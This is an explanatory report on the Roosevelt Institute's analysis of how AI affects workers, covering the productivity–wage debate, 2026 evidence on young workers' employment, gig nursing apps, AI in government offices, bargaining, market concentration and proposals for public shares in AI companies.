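# The Roosevelt Institute on AI, workers and concentrated economic power

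## The institute and its argument that power decides who gains from technology

The Roosevelt Institute is a progressive economic policy think tank in New York. It took its present form in 1987, when a memorial foundation for Franklin D. Roosevelt merged with one for Eleanor Roosevelt. It is the nonprofit partner of the Franklin D. Roosevelt Presidential Library and Museum. The Roosevelt Institute (2026) describes itself as "working to rebalance power in the economy and democracy". Economic power here means the ability of a firm or group to set terms that others must accept, such as wages, prices or the design of a technology. Worker power is workers' ability to influence pay, conditions and workplace decisions through unions, law or the option of leaving for another job.

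Elizabeth Wilkins, a lawyer, has led the institute since 2025. In the Biden administration she advised the White House chief of staff and held senior posts at the Federal Trade Commission, including chief of staff to its chair, Lina Khan. The commission enforces competition and consumer protection law. The institute has a sister organization for advocacy, Roosevelt Forward. The two work closely, and Roosevelt Forward has sent at least one newsletter of Roosevelt Institute news.

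The Roosevelt Institute has six research programs, on corporate power, taxes, the macroeconomy, climate policy, race and democracy, and the power and security of workers. It has no separate program on AI. Its work on the subject appears in commissioned reports (such as those on nursing and on government offices), short briefs (such as one from 2024 on worker voice), blog posts and op-eds. The topics range from public equity (company shares that government owns on the public's behalf) to Wilkins's case against letting AI companies regulate themselves.

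Many of the people involved in the Roosevelt Institute's work have their main jobs elsewhere. Virginia Doellgast, who became a fellow in January 2026, is a Cornell professor studying how AI affects job quality in telecommunications and game development. The AI group in the institute's *Good Life Residents* program consists of three people from the Center for Public Enterprise, the Open Markets Institute and the Ford Foundation, who write short policy essays over six months. A Roosevelt publication therefore mainly gives its author's view, and only sometimes the institute's position. The institute and a research center at Duke University jointly published *Don't Fear the Robots*, the June 2018 report that lays out the underlying economics most fully, but Mark Paul, who wrote it, takes sole responsibility for its contents.

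### The 2018 argument

Paul was then a Roosevelt fellow and a postdoctoral economist at Duke. He was writing against a run of forecasts that robots would soon cause mass unemployment. He thought the forecasts distracted from the real problem of how the economy's rules divide the gains from technology.

He starts with labor productivity, the amount an average worker produces in an hour. For much of the 20th century, productivity and wages in the United States rose almost in step. Productivity kept climbing after the 1970s, and by 2018 an hour of work yielded roughly three times what it had in 1960. But the hourly pay of production and non-supervisory workers largely stopped rising with it, according to figures Paul takes from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement.

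Suppose a worker produces $40 of output an hour and earns $24 of it, or 60 percent. New equipment then raises output by half, to $60, with prices unchanged. If pay also rises by half, to $36, the worker's share stays at 60 percent. If pay rises by only a tenth, to $26.40, the share falls to 44 percent. The equipment is the same in both cases, but in the second, $9.60 an hour, or $19,200 over a 2,000-hour year, goes to someone else instead of the worker. In Paul's view, institutions such as unions, property law and employment policy determine who gets that money.

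Paul acknowledges disagreement over how far the link between productivity and pay has broken. He cites a 2017 paper by Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, who found that typical pay still tends to grow faster when productivity does. They interpret this to mean that productivity still pushes wages up while other forces hold them down. This casts doubt on the word "broken", but it is compatible with Paul's main claim, since a decline in worker power could be one of those forces.

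Paul distinguished between destroying jobs and destroying work. Jobs do disappear. The number of longshoremen at West Coast ports fell from about 100,000 in 1950 to 10,500 in 2002, after shipping containers came into use. But the amount of work is not fixed, and in 2017 alone the US economy lost 62.6 million jobs and created 64.7 million. Paul also doubted that a wave of automation was near. Productivity had grown by only 1.2 percent a year since 2005, compared with 2.7 percent between 1947 and 1973, business investment was weak, and few workers were leaving or losing their jobs.

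Paul makes five proposals and gives most weight to full employment, meaning that everyone who seeks a job can find one. Displaced workers would then find new jobs quickly, and firms would have to compete for staff, which would pull wages back towards productivity. Higher wages would also give firms a reason to invest in better equipment. To reach full employment, Paul wants the Federal Reserve to take its employment mandate as seriously as its inflation target, public spending to keep up demand, and a federal job guarantee as a backstop. The obvious risk is inflation if wage demands outrun productivity. Paul answered that unemployment stood at 4.1 percent with little sign of such inflation.

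A patent or copyright is a monopoly that government grants. It lets the owner charge well above cost and keeps rivals from using the invention. Paul calls this the primary reason that new technology widens inequality in the United States. Copyright terms had grown from 58 years in 1975 to 95. Shorter terms would cut the owners' excess profits, lower prices and spread new methods to more firms. A bolder proposal, which he takes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, is for the public to pay for innovations and then give them away.

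The other three proposals are shorter. Federal research agencies already influence technology through what they fund, so they could favor tools that complement workers over tools that replace them, since complementary tools tend to raise demand for labor. Work sharing would spread the available hours, either through a permanently shorter week or by cutting everyone's hours instead of laying people off in a downturn, as Germany did in the Great Recession. Paul concedes that shorter hours do not create jobs one for one. Free higher education and training would help people change occupation without taking on debt, though he regards education as necessary but far from sufficient. Collective bargaining and limits on market power, which are prominent in the institute's later work, appear only in a closing list of other ideas to consider.

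A year later the emphasis had moved towards the workplace. The Roosevelt Institute's *Progress in the 21st Century Does Not Have to Leave Workers Behind* (2019), a blog post on a brief by Rakeen Mabud, treats technology as neither good nor evil in itself and warns that unchecked monitoring tools will help employers exploit workers more effectively.

### Two neighboring positions

The Economic Policy Institute takes the argument about power further than Paul does. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, begin by comparing two models. If labor markets are competitive, supply and demand set the wage, and economists try to explain a large rise in inequality by looking for a technology that changed demand. If workers instead face obstacles to changing jobs, such as a new commute, new child care or different health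 insurance, employers can hold pay down without losing their staff. A range of wages is then compatible with the same level of employment, and unions, minimum wages and the unemployment rate determine where in that range pay settles.

In the second model, technology can still hurt workers by making surveillance cheaper. An employer can get effort from workers by paying them well enough that they fear losing the job, or by watching them closely. Cheaper surveillance makes employers more likely to choose watching. Bivens and Zipperer's example is the "black box" in long-haul trucks. Trucking companies first installed it to check that drivers rested, and later used it to make sure they paid only for time spent moving cargo. Its data could also be used to prove how many unpaid hours a driver spends queuing at a port. Bivens and Zipperer think a strong Teamsters union in the 1950s would have refused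 the device.

Bivens and Zipperer conclude that very little AI-specific labor market policy would help workers much, and that government should strengthen unions and social insurance and keep unemployment low. Their program has no real counterpart to Paul's plan to steer research. Their best historical evidence is the late 1990s, when the internet spread, productivity accelerated, and low unemployment raised wages broadly. They also find that faster productivity growth went with lower unemployment across the dozen or so business cycles since the Second World War. That is a small sample, and a new technology may not follow the pattern of past ones. Bivens and Zipperer say they could be wrong about AI.

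Three MIT economists disagree about where policy can get a grip. For Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the direction of the technology is itself open to choice. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skill and expertise more valuable, and they sort innovations into five kinds:

- labor-augmenting tools, which make workers faster at what they already do;
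- capital-augmenting tools, which do the same for machines;
- automation, which hands workers' tasks to machines;
- expertise-leveling tools, which let less expert workers do what only experts did before;
- tools that create new tasks requiring new expertise.

The economists argue that only tools that create new tasks are unambiguously good for workers. They illustrate this with three imaginary products for aircraft mechanics. The first directs an untrained person through every repair, so the airline no longer has a reason to pay for a certified mechanic's knowledge. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults but also lets novices compete with veterans. The third prepares mechanics to service spacecraft, work that hardly anyone does now, so few existing jobs are at risk.

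New tasks have mattered a great deal historically. The economists cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. They fear that firms now invest too little in creating such tasks. When workers earn more than they could elsewhere, a firm may automate their jobs just to keep the extra pay for itself, even if productivity falls. Developers build what such firms want to buy, and the AI field's fixation on machines that outdo humans at everything also favors automation over new tasks.

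Their nine remedies overlap heavily with Roosevelt's interests: using public spending in health care and education to shape demand for AI, building AI expertise in government, directing research grants, running prize-style competitions, evening out a tax code that taxes hiring more heavily than software, enforcing antitrust law (the law against monopolies, harmful mergers and agreements between competitors), giving workers a voice, protecting workers' expertise from uncompensated use as training data, and loosening occupational licensing. They disagree with Paul on intellectual property. He wants weaker protection so that knowledge spreads, while they want workers to have stronger legal ownership of what they know and create.

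The evidence for underinvestment is thin, and Acemoglu and colleagues call it anecdotal. Their argument also depends heavily on their judgment that AI is not reliable enough to replace most experts and that machines surpassing all human capabilities are a distant prospect, and such judgments can quickly become outdated. One of their examples partly supports Bivens and Zipperer. They guess that an AI assistant that coaches custodial workers with disabilities is technically much like the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss its delivery drivers. The two differ in the intention behind them. In a case like this, better design protects workers only as long as the employer wants it to, so the outcome still depends on who has power.

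### What the 2026 employment data say about the optimism of 2018

Paul's confidence about jobs now faces a serious test from the most closely watched study of AI and employment, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The economist Erik Brynjolfsson was one of the techno-optimists Paul was arguing with in 2018. The study uses records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, divides them into five equal groups, and compares employment since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

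Overall, they find no sign of mass displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The exception is workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, 110 young people would now work in them for every 89 who do, a shortfall of 19 percent. The shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has hardly adjusted.

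The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and hardly at all from firms letting them go. Paul looked for automation in the rate at which workers left or lost their jobs, so his method would have missed a slowdown in hiring.

Whether AI caused the gap is less certain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive. The evidence for AI's role is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and appears where people use AI to automate tasks but not where they use it to complement their own work. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy research institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain. The evidence against is that the gap shrinks after accounting for education, exposed and unexposed occupations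 were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. It seems most reasonable to treat AI as one cause among several, but nobody can yet say how much of the gap it explains.

The evidence on white-collar work as a whole is cruder. Axios reported in *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) that employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services peaked in November 2022 and had fallen by 1.9 percent by early 2026, while private employment elsewhere grew by 4.1 percent. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, estimates in *Three Million Missing Jobs* that employment in these sectors is roughly 3 million jobs, or about 8 percent, below its old trend. He says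 the shortfall did not come mainly from mass layoffs.

The figure depends heavily on the trend line. Levanon extended the sectors' 2015–2019 annual growth rate of 1.9 percent to 2026, while allowing that a cautious reader might prefer a figure of 2 million. The calculation has no comparison group without AI. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), a summary of press coverage from February, lists streamlining and corrections to pandemic-era overhiring alongside automation, and the calculation cannot separate their effects.

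One part of the white-collar evidence counts against Paul's forecast. He argued that real automation would show up as rising productivity, and he did not expect productivity to rise. Axios reports that output in the core white-collar sectors kept growing over three years while their employment shrank, and Levanon credits those sectors with driving an economy-wide productivity surge. Paul's broader claim, that technology eliminates jobs but not work, has held up so far.

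Paul's main remedy, full employment, looks less complete than it did, because the gap for young workers widened while national unemployment was low. Paul could fairly reply that low unemployment is not full employment as he defines it, and that the country never tried a job guarantee. But a tight labor market is supposed to help people by letting them move to another employer, which does not help a 23-year-old whom no firm has yet hired in an exposed occupation. Unions have a similar limitation, because they bargain mainly for people who already have the job.

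## Studies of AI at work and the case for bargaining over it

The Roosevelt Institute has published two reports on how jobs change when software takes over part of the work, which employment figures show little about. One covers nurses who find shifts through apps, and the other covers staff in state and local government offices. The nursing apps are a clear case of algorithmic management, in which software assigns, prices, monitors or rates work in place of a human manager. In the government offices, software does some of the clerical work, and staff deal with whatever it gets wrong or cannot do.

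### How a nursing app works

For *Uber for Nursing*, Wells and Spilda (2024) interviewed 15 registered nurses and 14 nursing assistants, who need only a month or two of training after high school. All had taken shifts through at least one of four apps: CareRev, Clipboard Health, ShiftKey and ShiftMed. The AI Now Institute published a sequel with the same title in 2026, which adds newer details about the apps and a study of the companies' lobbying. Wells and Spilda wrote the sequel with the policy analyst Maya Pinto, so it does not independently confirm the first report.

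A worker joins the platform without an interview by uploading her license, vaccination records, and tuberculosis and drug test results. A hospital or nursing home that contracts with the platform posts a shift, usually for a single day. The app shows the shift to nearby workers, and two workers may see different pay for it.

The apps set pay in different ways. CareRev sells hospitals a tool that recommends hourly rates based on market demand and past performance. ShiftKey and Clipboard Health let workers bid against one another, and the lowest bid wins. ShiftKey suggests a figure to bid (a nursing assistant in Georgia saw $23.25 once and $25.58 another time), and after too many bids it directs the worker to take the facility's default rate. Some Clipboard Health auctions last five minutes. The bids are private, and nobody can cancel the shift once the app has booked it.

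Suppose a nursing home posts an eight-hour shift and three assistants would each like $24 an hour. None of them can see the others' bids. One bids $24, another bids $22, and the third, whose rent is due, bids $20 and wins. She earns $160 instead of $192. The two losers now know they asked too much, so for the next shift they bid $19 and $18. The winner earns $144 for the same work, a quarter less than the $192 each of the three originally wanted.

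The result requires more bidders than shifts. If the nursing home had three empty shifts and one interested assistant, she could hold out for $24 or more. That may be why gig rates in the study are fairly high. The assistants reported an average of $22 an hour, compared with $18.33 for employed assistants nationally, and the nurses reported $59, compared with $45.42. The gig rates are before expenses and payroll taxes and come without benefits. Bidding can still push pay below what an understaffed facility would otherwise have offered, but the interviews cannot show by how much.

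Wells and Spilda also suggest that the apps may set each worker's pay using her past bids or even her debts. Their evidence does not establish this, because workers can see that rates differ but not why.

Once a worker has a shift, she clocks in and out through her phone, which also tracks her on the way to work. A weak signal can cost her part of her pay. Facilities rate her attendance, punctuality and performance, and the platforms also score her themselves. ShiftMed's reliability score depends on how many shifts she completes, how far in advance she cancels and whether she stays late. Staying late can count against her. A high score gives her earlier access to new shifts, and a low one can get her suspended.

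Canceling a shift has much milder consequences for the hospital than for the nurse. On CareRev, a hospital that cancels more than two hours ahead owes the nurse nothing. If it cancels later, she sometimes gets two to four hours' pay. If she cancels at the last minute, her rating falls, which reduces her access to work. A nurse in St. Louis said she arranges child care, then wakes at five in the morning to find out whether she has a shift.

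ShiftKey also charges workers fees, which in 2024 came to about $6 a shift: $3.67 for a "safety fee" towards background checks and similar costs, $2.14 for accident insurance and $0.21 for malpractice insurance. Immediate payment cost $2 more. By 2026 the basic charge had reached $7.97. The AI Now Institute calculates that an assistant who works eight hours at $23.25 an hour and has her pay sent to a debit card loses $11.69 of her $186, or about 6 percent.

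In the 2024 report, Wells and Spilda write that an assistant they call Ashley averages $23 an hour on ShiftKey but takes home roughly $13 after costs. The fees they list come to at most $8 a shift, or $1 an hour over eight hours. Self-employment tax would take about $3 more. Uniforms, equipment and unpaid time spent bidding may explain some of the remaining $6, but Wells and Spilda do not itemize them, which makes the $13 figure hard to reconstruct.

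### Who answers for safety

Workers bear much of the risk. CareRev, Clipboard Health and ShiftKey treat nurses as independent contractors, which excludes them from minimum wage, overtime, sick pay and workers' compensation laws, while ShiftMed treats its workers as employees. CareRev and Clipboard Health also require their nurses to take disputes to arbitration instead of court, and to cover losses they cause to the platform or the facility.

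A worker in Oregon, whom Wells and Spilda call Kristin, developed a hernia while moving a patient. Paramedics came but left without her because she could not get approval to leave. Clipboard Health then paid her nothing for the shift, on the grounds that she had walked out, and deactivated her account for two weeks. Another time, she tested positive for COVID-19 and could not work out how to cancel without losing attendance points. The facility refused to cancel for her, so she went to work sick.

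Patients face risks too, because most facilities give gig nurses no orientation. Workers said they had not known where to find supplies, how to open patient records or whom to call about a problem. After a resident died at a Nebraska nursing home, inspectors found that ShiftKey workers on duty had not properly completed a CPR checklist, and that ShiftKey gave no training in the facility's policies. The case shows how a safety duty can go unmet by both the platform and the facility, though one inspection cannot show that gig staffing raises death rates.

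Of the 29 workers, 13 said they had taken excessive risks with their own health or safety, and 14 said they could not live on app income alone. Yet 19 planned to keep using the apps because, overall, they liked the work. Many were looking after children or older relatives and needed to choose their hours. Wells and Spilda conclude that gig nursing is a symptom of poor conditions in regular jobs, which drive nurses away. They point out that the country has more licensed nurses than ever.

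These 29 people are not a representative sample. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn and through other participants, and acknowledge that nobody has a reliable estimate of how many gig nurses there are. They also did not interview employed staff at the same facilities, so a worker who has to look after 30 residents with equipment missing may be describing a badly run nursing home that treats its own employees no better. Some small details are inconsistent. Ashley is 31 and lives in Pennsylvania in the text, but is 35 and lives in Indiana in the appendix. The interviews are good evidence of how the apps work and what can go wrong, but not of how often it does.

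The companies present the same arrangements as freedom. A former chief executive of CareRev said that nurses are "ultimately empowered by becoming independent contractors". *The tech industry is applying an Uber-style 'gigification' model to nursing* (Bove, 2026) reports that Clipboard Health and ShiftKey did not immediately reply when Fortune asked them about the 2026 report. The general case for gig nursing, as Bove describes it, is that it helps to staff care for an aging population and gives nurses more control over their hours. But in a 2024 Massachusetts Nurses Association survey of more than 500 nurses, 59 percent said they would not be interested in finding work through an app as contractors.

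ShiftMed's model shows that a company can let nurses pick their shifts and still employ them. But a nursing assistant who had just worked 16 hours through ShiftMed learned that nobody was coming to relieve her, and when she phoned the company, it told her that the facility could make her stay another four hours. Wells and Spilda therefore think reclassifying workers as employees is not enough. They want legislators to assess and regulate gig nursing, and nurses to take part in decisions about technology from design to deployment. They do not say what specific rules should govern bidding, ratings or orientation, so their recommendations are much vaguer than their findings.

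### The platforms in state legislatures

The platforms have also been pursuing rules of their own. The AI Now Institute found that since 2022 at least 17 states had considered or adopted measures that treat gig nursing platforms as something other than health care staffing agencies. Many states require those agencies to register and to report what they charge and pay. Uber similarly persuaded states that it was not a taxi company.

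The AI Now Institute counts eight "additional" states where broader laws already exempt platform work from some worker protections. Three of them (Iowa, Louisiana and Tennessee) are also among the 17, so the total is 22 states, not 25. The institute found that platforms lobbied in 12 of the 17. It lists their involvement as unknown in the other five, including Colorado, whose 2022 law goes furthest by exempting the platforms from all of the state's staffing agency rules.

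The more drastic proposals would exempt platforms from employment laws such as those on minimum wages or workers' compensation. They had advanced in six states, but none had become law by April 2026. One such bill died in Wisconsin. A state senator who cosponsored it had compared the platforms to an online bulletin board, but platforms generally vet workers, score them, collect fees from them and handle their pay, which a bulletin board does not do. When a union representative asked another sponsor whether platforms follow the same model as staffing agencies, he answered, "Correct." Insurers also opposed the bill, and a representative of long-term care facilities testified that it was hard to make sure platform workers had the right training.

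New York's 2025 law instead makes platforms register and report like staffing agencies. Clipboard Health, Nursa and Kare, which all lobbied in the state, do not operate there under the new rules. The AI Now Institute presents the law as an alternative to deregulation, but does not ask what nurses who valued the flexibility lost, or whether platforms that employ their workers could offer it instead.

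### AI in government offices

Public administrators, about a third of whom belong to unions, decide who gets food assistance, issue permits and answer the public's questions. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey 2025) examines how state and local offices use AI for this work. Shorey, a communication researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, drew on local news, academic papers, government documents and private meetings with officials, researchers and technology companies. This method turns up instructive cases, but it cannot show how often the tools succeed, especially since failures are more likely to make the news.

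AI appeals to state and local governments because they struggle to fill jobs. In November 2023, they had twice as many openings as hires. Idaho's head of human resources said that many jobs would need technological solutions, and spoke of using fewer staff to enroll people in benefits. Shorey examines four uses of AI.

**Chatbots.** Older chatbots match keywords to answers staff wrote in advance. Georgia covered most of the public's questions with 30 such answers, and a Texas bot has given more than 21 million responses. Generative chatbots can handle a wider range of questions, but nobody checks their answers before users see them. When journalists asked New York City's chatbot whether an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, it answered yes, although doing so is illegal.

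Even a chatbot that works well changes the job, because it answers the easy questions and leaves staff with the hard cases, often from people already annoyed that it couldn't help them. Interviews with public administrators suggest that calls get shorter overall. Shorey argues that the work also becomes more intense and less rewarding, although she infers this from research on similar situations and did not measure it.

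San Jose uses AI to caption public meetings in almost 50 languages, for less than it used to spend on human interpreters for three. San Francisco declined to use such tools because it considered them too error-prone. Mistakes matter more in benefits offices, where confusing "fired" with "laid off" can affect whether someone qualifies for unemployment insurance. An employee who does not speak the language cannot catch the mistake, so bilingual colleagues have to check the translation. If nobody checks, the applicant has to deal with the consequences.

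**Summarization.** A Los Angeles nonprofit built a chatbot for case managers, who otherwise have to search long documents such as a 417-page handbook for a single relief program. It is one of the more careful designs in the report, because it draws on approved documents and links to them so that staff can check its answers. But cities' guidelines generally tell employees to verify AI output, which makes them responsible for errors in a tool that someone else chose. New Hampshire is exploring a chatbot that would interview people in contested unemployment claims and summarize the facts for a human reviewer.

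Nevada was developing a tool to help clear 40,000 unemployment appeals. It would transcribe each hearing, summarize the evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human would make the final decision, but legal experts worry that a system built for speed will push reviewers to agree with it quickly. In Idaho and Arkansas, older algorithms cut disabled people's home-care hours without explanation. Idaho at first refused to explain its software, calling it a trade secret. Courts ruled against both programs.

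The clearest case of work being shifted onto other people is an older one from Indiana, which replaced in-person interviews for Medicaid and food assistance with online forms and a call center. Applicants had to enter their own data, book a follow-up interview and fax in their documents, so part of the labor the state appeared to save was done by applicants, unpaid. Inexperienced call-center staff could not keep up with the complex cases or the millions of pages. Denials rose by 50 percent, and the remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes. Many of them burned out and left.

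Some of Shorey's evidence on accuracy is dated. She cites an Australian government test in which people beat AI at summarizing on every criterion, but language models have improved greatly since. She answers this kind of objection by arguing that governments should not test unproven tools on the public while waiting for them to improve. Her stronger point is that however good the tool is, someone has to handle the cases it cannot, and a manager who cuts staff as soon as the tool arrives leaves fewer people to do it.

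Automation can also be designed to limit the harm from mistakes. The Social Security Administration uses an algorithm to find disability claims that are very likely to succeed and moves them up the queue for human review. If the algorithm overlooks someone, that person waits longer but does not lose the claim. Experts regard this as one of government's most successful uses of AI, though it favors common conditions over complicated ones such as mental illness.

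The Roosevelt Institute does not oppose automating benefits in principle. In November 2026 it published a road map for automating benefit enrollment through publicly controlled digital infrastructure. Automatic enrollment could reverse what happened in Indiana if agencies used records they already held instead of making applicants resubmit them. It would also link more personal data, and Shorey warns that privacy protection for state and local records is uneven. Public control makes officials answerable for the system, but the program Idaho built in-house was still secretive.

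### Bargaining as the remedy

*Good Labor Policy Is Good Technology Policy*, a February 2024 brief by the policy researcher Beth Gutelius, sets out the institute's general answer to these problems. It calls for stronger protections at work, wider rights to organize and bargain, and enforcement of existing rules. In a passage that Wells and Spilda quote, Gutelius recommends these policies as a way to shape the effects of technology "on an ongoing basis". This is the main advantage bargaining has over a law about a particular tool, because a union can reopen the subject when a scheduling app changes, whereas legislators would have to predict what the next app will do.

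Protections could guarantee nurses sick pay and a minimum wage whether or not they get their shifts through an app. Bargaining could cover the apps' cancellation rules and appeals of bad ratings. Enforcement would deal with companies that misclassify employees as contractors. Bove reports that an appeals court upheld a $9.3 million ruling against Steadfast Medical Staffing, which had misclassified around 1,100 nursing professionals.

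Nurses have a precedent for controlling how a third party places them. In the first half of the 20th century, most hospital nurses found work through private-duty registries. Women ran the registries, which negotiated collective agreements on pay, schedules and conditions. Like today's apps, the registries matched nurses to hospitals that needed them, but the nurses had far more say over the terms. The registries declined in the 1950s, when hospitals began hiring nurses directly.

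Worker classification is an obstacle to reviving anything like that. US labor law gives employees, but not independent contractors, the right to bargain collectively, so the platforms' campaign on legal status also affects whether gig nurses can use Gutelius's remedy at all. Only one of the 29 workers in the 2024 study reported taking a shift at a unionized facility. Wells and Spilda cite research linking nurses' unions to better patient outcomes, including fewer COVID-19 deaths in unionized nursing homes, though such comparisons alone do not prove that unions would improve gig work.

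Government offices are a more promising place to start, since their workers are employees and many already have a union. In 2025 Pennsylvania's governor announced AI principles together with the Service Employees International Union, which represents the state's benefits and social services workers. The principles provide for a group that will evaluate AI from the workers' perspective. Shorey considers this the most significant support for government workers among the policies she reviewed. But advice is weaker than bargaining, because management doesn't have to follow it. In November 2026 the Roosevelt Institute went further and urged labor reforms to support bargaining over AI.

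The main objection is that bargaining gives workers little leverage over an employer that no longer needs them. Gutelius largely concedes this, acknowledging that worker voice may soften job losses but cannot always prevent them. A union can win notice, retraining or severance pay, and sometimes a slower rollout, but it cannot easily save a job once software does it better and for less money.

The nursing apps also show that technology can weaken bargaining before it eliminates any jobs. The AI Now Institute cites a 2026 study of Minnesota nursing homes in which workers were afraid to strike because the facility might replace them with temporary staff. An app that can fill a shift within minutes makes that threat more credible. Bargaining rights are therefore likely to help most where employers still depend on their current workers. For workers who lose their jobs anyway, the institute proposes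 public ownership, which could give them a share of the gains that does not depend on a wage.

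## Market concentration, public ownership and the direction of investment

Public ownership could give displaced workers a meaningful income only if AI companies earn large profits and keep them. Whether they do depends partly on market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman 2024) gives the fullest legal account of concentration in AI. Narechania and Sitaraman are law professors at Berkeley and Vanderbilt, and the Roosevelt Institute did not publish their article.

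### How control of AI can reinforce itself

Narechania and Sitaraman divide AI into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When they were writing, ChatGPT used the GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made. New applications appear constantly, but they depend on a few suppliers. A handful of firms dominate chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing. The model layer is more mixed, with some companies letting developers download their models and others only selling access.

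Narechania and Sitaraman list copying, self-preferencing, lock-in and anticompetitive acquisitions among the harms of concentration. Suppose, for example, that a start-up sells a legal research tool built on another company's model. The model's owner sets the price of access and can see demand growing, so it launches its own legal tool and gives it cheaper access. By then the start-up has designed its software around the model and switching would be expensive, so it agrees to sell itself to the owner. The owner's profits help pay for the next model, which a newcomer would have to match before it had any customers. Narechania and Sitaraman also warn about supply failures, inequality and corporate influence over public information.

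Antitrust law mostly deals with such conduct afterwards, through lawsuits. Narechania and Sitaraman expect rules set in advance to work better. They take structural separation, nondiscrimination and interoperability rules from the law of networks and utilities, and propose public options as a separate tool:

- **Structural separation** keeps a company that controls one layer from competing in another. The model's owner could not sell a legal tool at all.
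- **Nondiscrimination rules** let it sell one, but only if the start-up gets access on the same terms. Regulators may also limit the price.
- **Interoperability rules** make systems work together, so that the start-up can change models without rebuilding its product.
- **Public options** are services that government provides alongside private ones, such as publicly run computing or models.

Equal terms do not help the start-up much if the price is too high for everyone, and separation could cut model developers off from their richest backers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), large US technology companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

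Narechania and Sitaraman think the industry's structure is stable enough to regulate now, and that waiting would give companies time to entrench themselves. *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?*, from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, describes a market in which AI models routinely overtake one another. Both views can be right, because the best model can change every few months while competing developers all rent from the same cloud providers and buy the same chips. The case for utility-style rules is therefore stronger for chips and cloud computing than for models.

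### Worker power against AI monopolies

Elizabeth Wilkins, the institute's president, wrote about market concentration in a September 2025 piece for the Aspen Institute's *Future of Work Initiative*. Roosevelt Forward's *To Confront AI Monopolies, We Need Worker Power* (2025) summarizes her argument that a few companies, such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, already decide by themselves how to develop AI, and that their owners and top managers gain while workers and communities are left worse off. Wilkins wants workers to have enough power to match these companies.

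Wilkins proposes requiring large technology companies to hold federal charters that put workers on their boards and oblige directors to consider workers, communities and society as well as profits. Workers would also bargain by sector, so that one agreement covers a whole industry and no firm gains by offering worse terms. She acknowledges "the enormity of the task".

Sectoral bargaining fits the problem better than board seats do, because a worker elected to the board by an AI company's staff would not necessarily represent the people whose jobs the product changes. A nurse who gets shifts through an app has little in common with an engineer at OpenAI, who may own shares that rise when customers cut their payrolls. Both proposals aim to give workers more say over large companies, but neither makes the market less concentrated.

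### The argument for public shares

By mid-2026 the federal government was already buying stakes in companies. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counts 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion, including a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered the government 5 percent of his company and suggested that other AI companies do the same. Senator Bernie Sanders went further in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He argued that AI was built from humanity's collective knowledge, largely without permission or payment, so the public should share in both the wealth and the control.

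Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend a version of the senator's idea in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, an article in The Nation. The institute promoted it in its newsletter, *How to Keep Big Tech from Deciding Our AI Futures* (2026). Todd Tucker directs the institute's work on trade and industrial policy (government action to steer investment towards chosen sectors or goals). Wilkins is the institute's president, so the article comes closer to an institutional position than most of the reports by fellows.

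Wilkins and Tucker start from the premise that a few companies are remaking work and public debate while voters have no say in how. Voters do not elect OpenAI's board, for example, or decide whether new data centers run on gas or wind. But they do elect legislators, who can regulate all of this, so Wilkins and Tucker need to show that share ownership adds something to regulation.

Wilkins and Tucker argue that shares come with votes and often board seats, which let officials influence decisions from the inside. A public director could oppose a gas-powered data center while the company was still planning it, or reverse an order to produce misleading AI content for quick profit. They consider this influence more important than the money. AI may be a bubble, and even at current valuations they expect dividends of only tens of billions of dollars a year, a small amount next to the federal budget.

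They also think ownership works faster than grants, loans or antitrust cases. A Biden-era clean energy fund took two years to commit its grants, and the Trump administration then ended it. Within months of gaining partial control over US Steel, the Trump administration made the company reopen a unionized plant in Illinois. But that control came from a "golden share", a special stake the administration obtained as a condition of approving a merger. The case shows that negotiated powers can work quickly, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary shares can.

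Wilkins and Tucker point to state shareholdings abroad, in companies such as Volkswagen and Renault, and to several sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). Norway's fund uses its votes to limit executive pay and promote employee representation on boards, and the government has told it to push the more than 7,000 companies it invests in towards net-zero emissions by 2050. France's fund presses for climate disclosure, and Singapore's promotes environmental and social targets. These examples show that public funds can pursue goals besides profit, but not how much companies changed as a result. A fund with shares in thousands of companies is also a weak guide to how public ownership of half of a few companies would work.

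Wilkins and Tucker concede that the US government might use its shares badly, since a timid administration could defer to management and a corrupt one could enrich the president's family. They want Congress to oversee shareholder votes as it oversees regulation and to make sure the public's representatives are independent of management. They would tackle corporate money in politics through campaign finance and court reform. These proposals are general directions more than detailed rules, and campaign finance and court reform would be hard to achieve.

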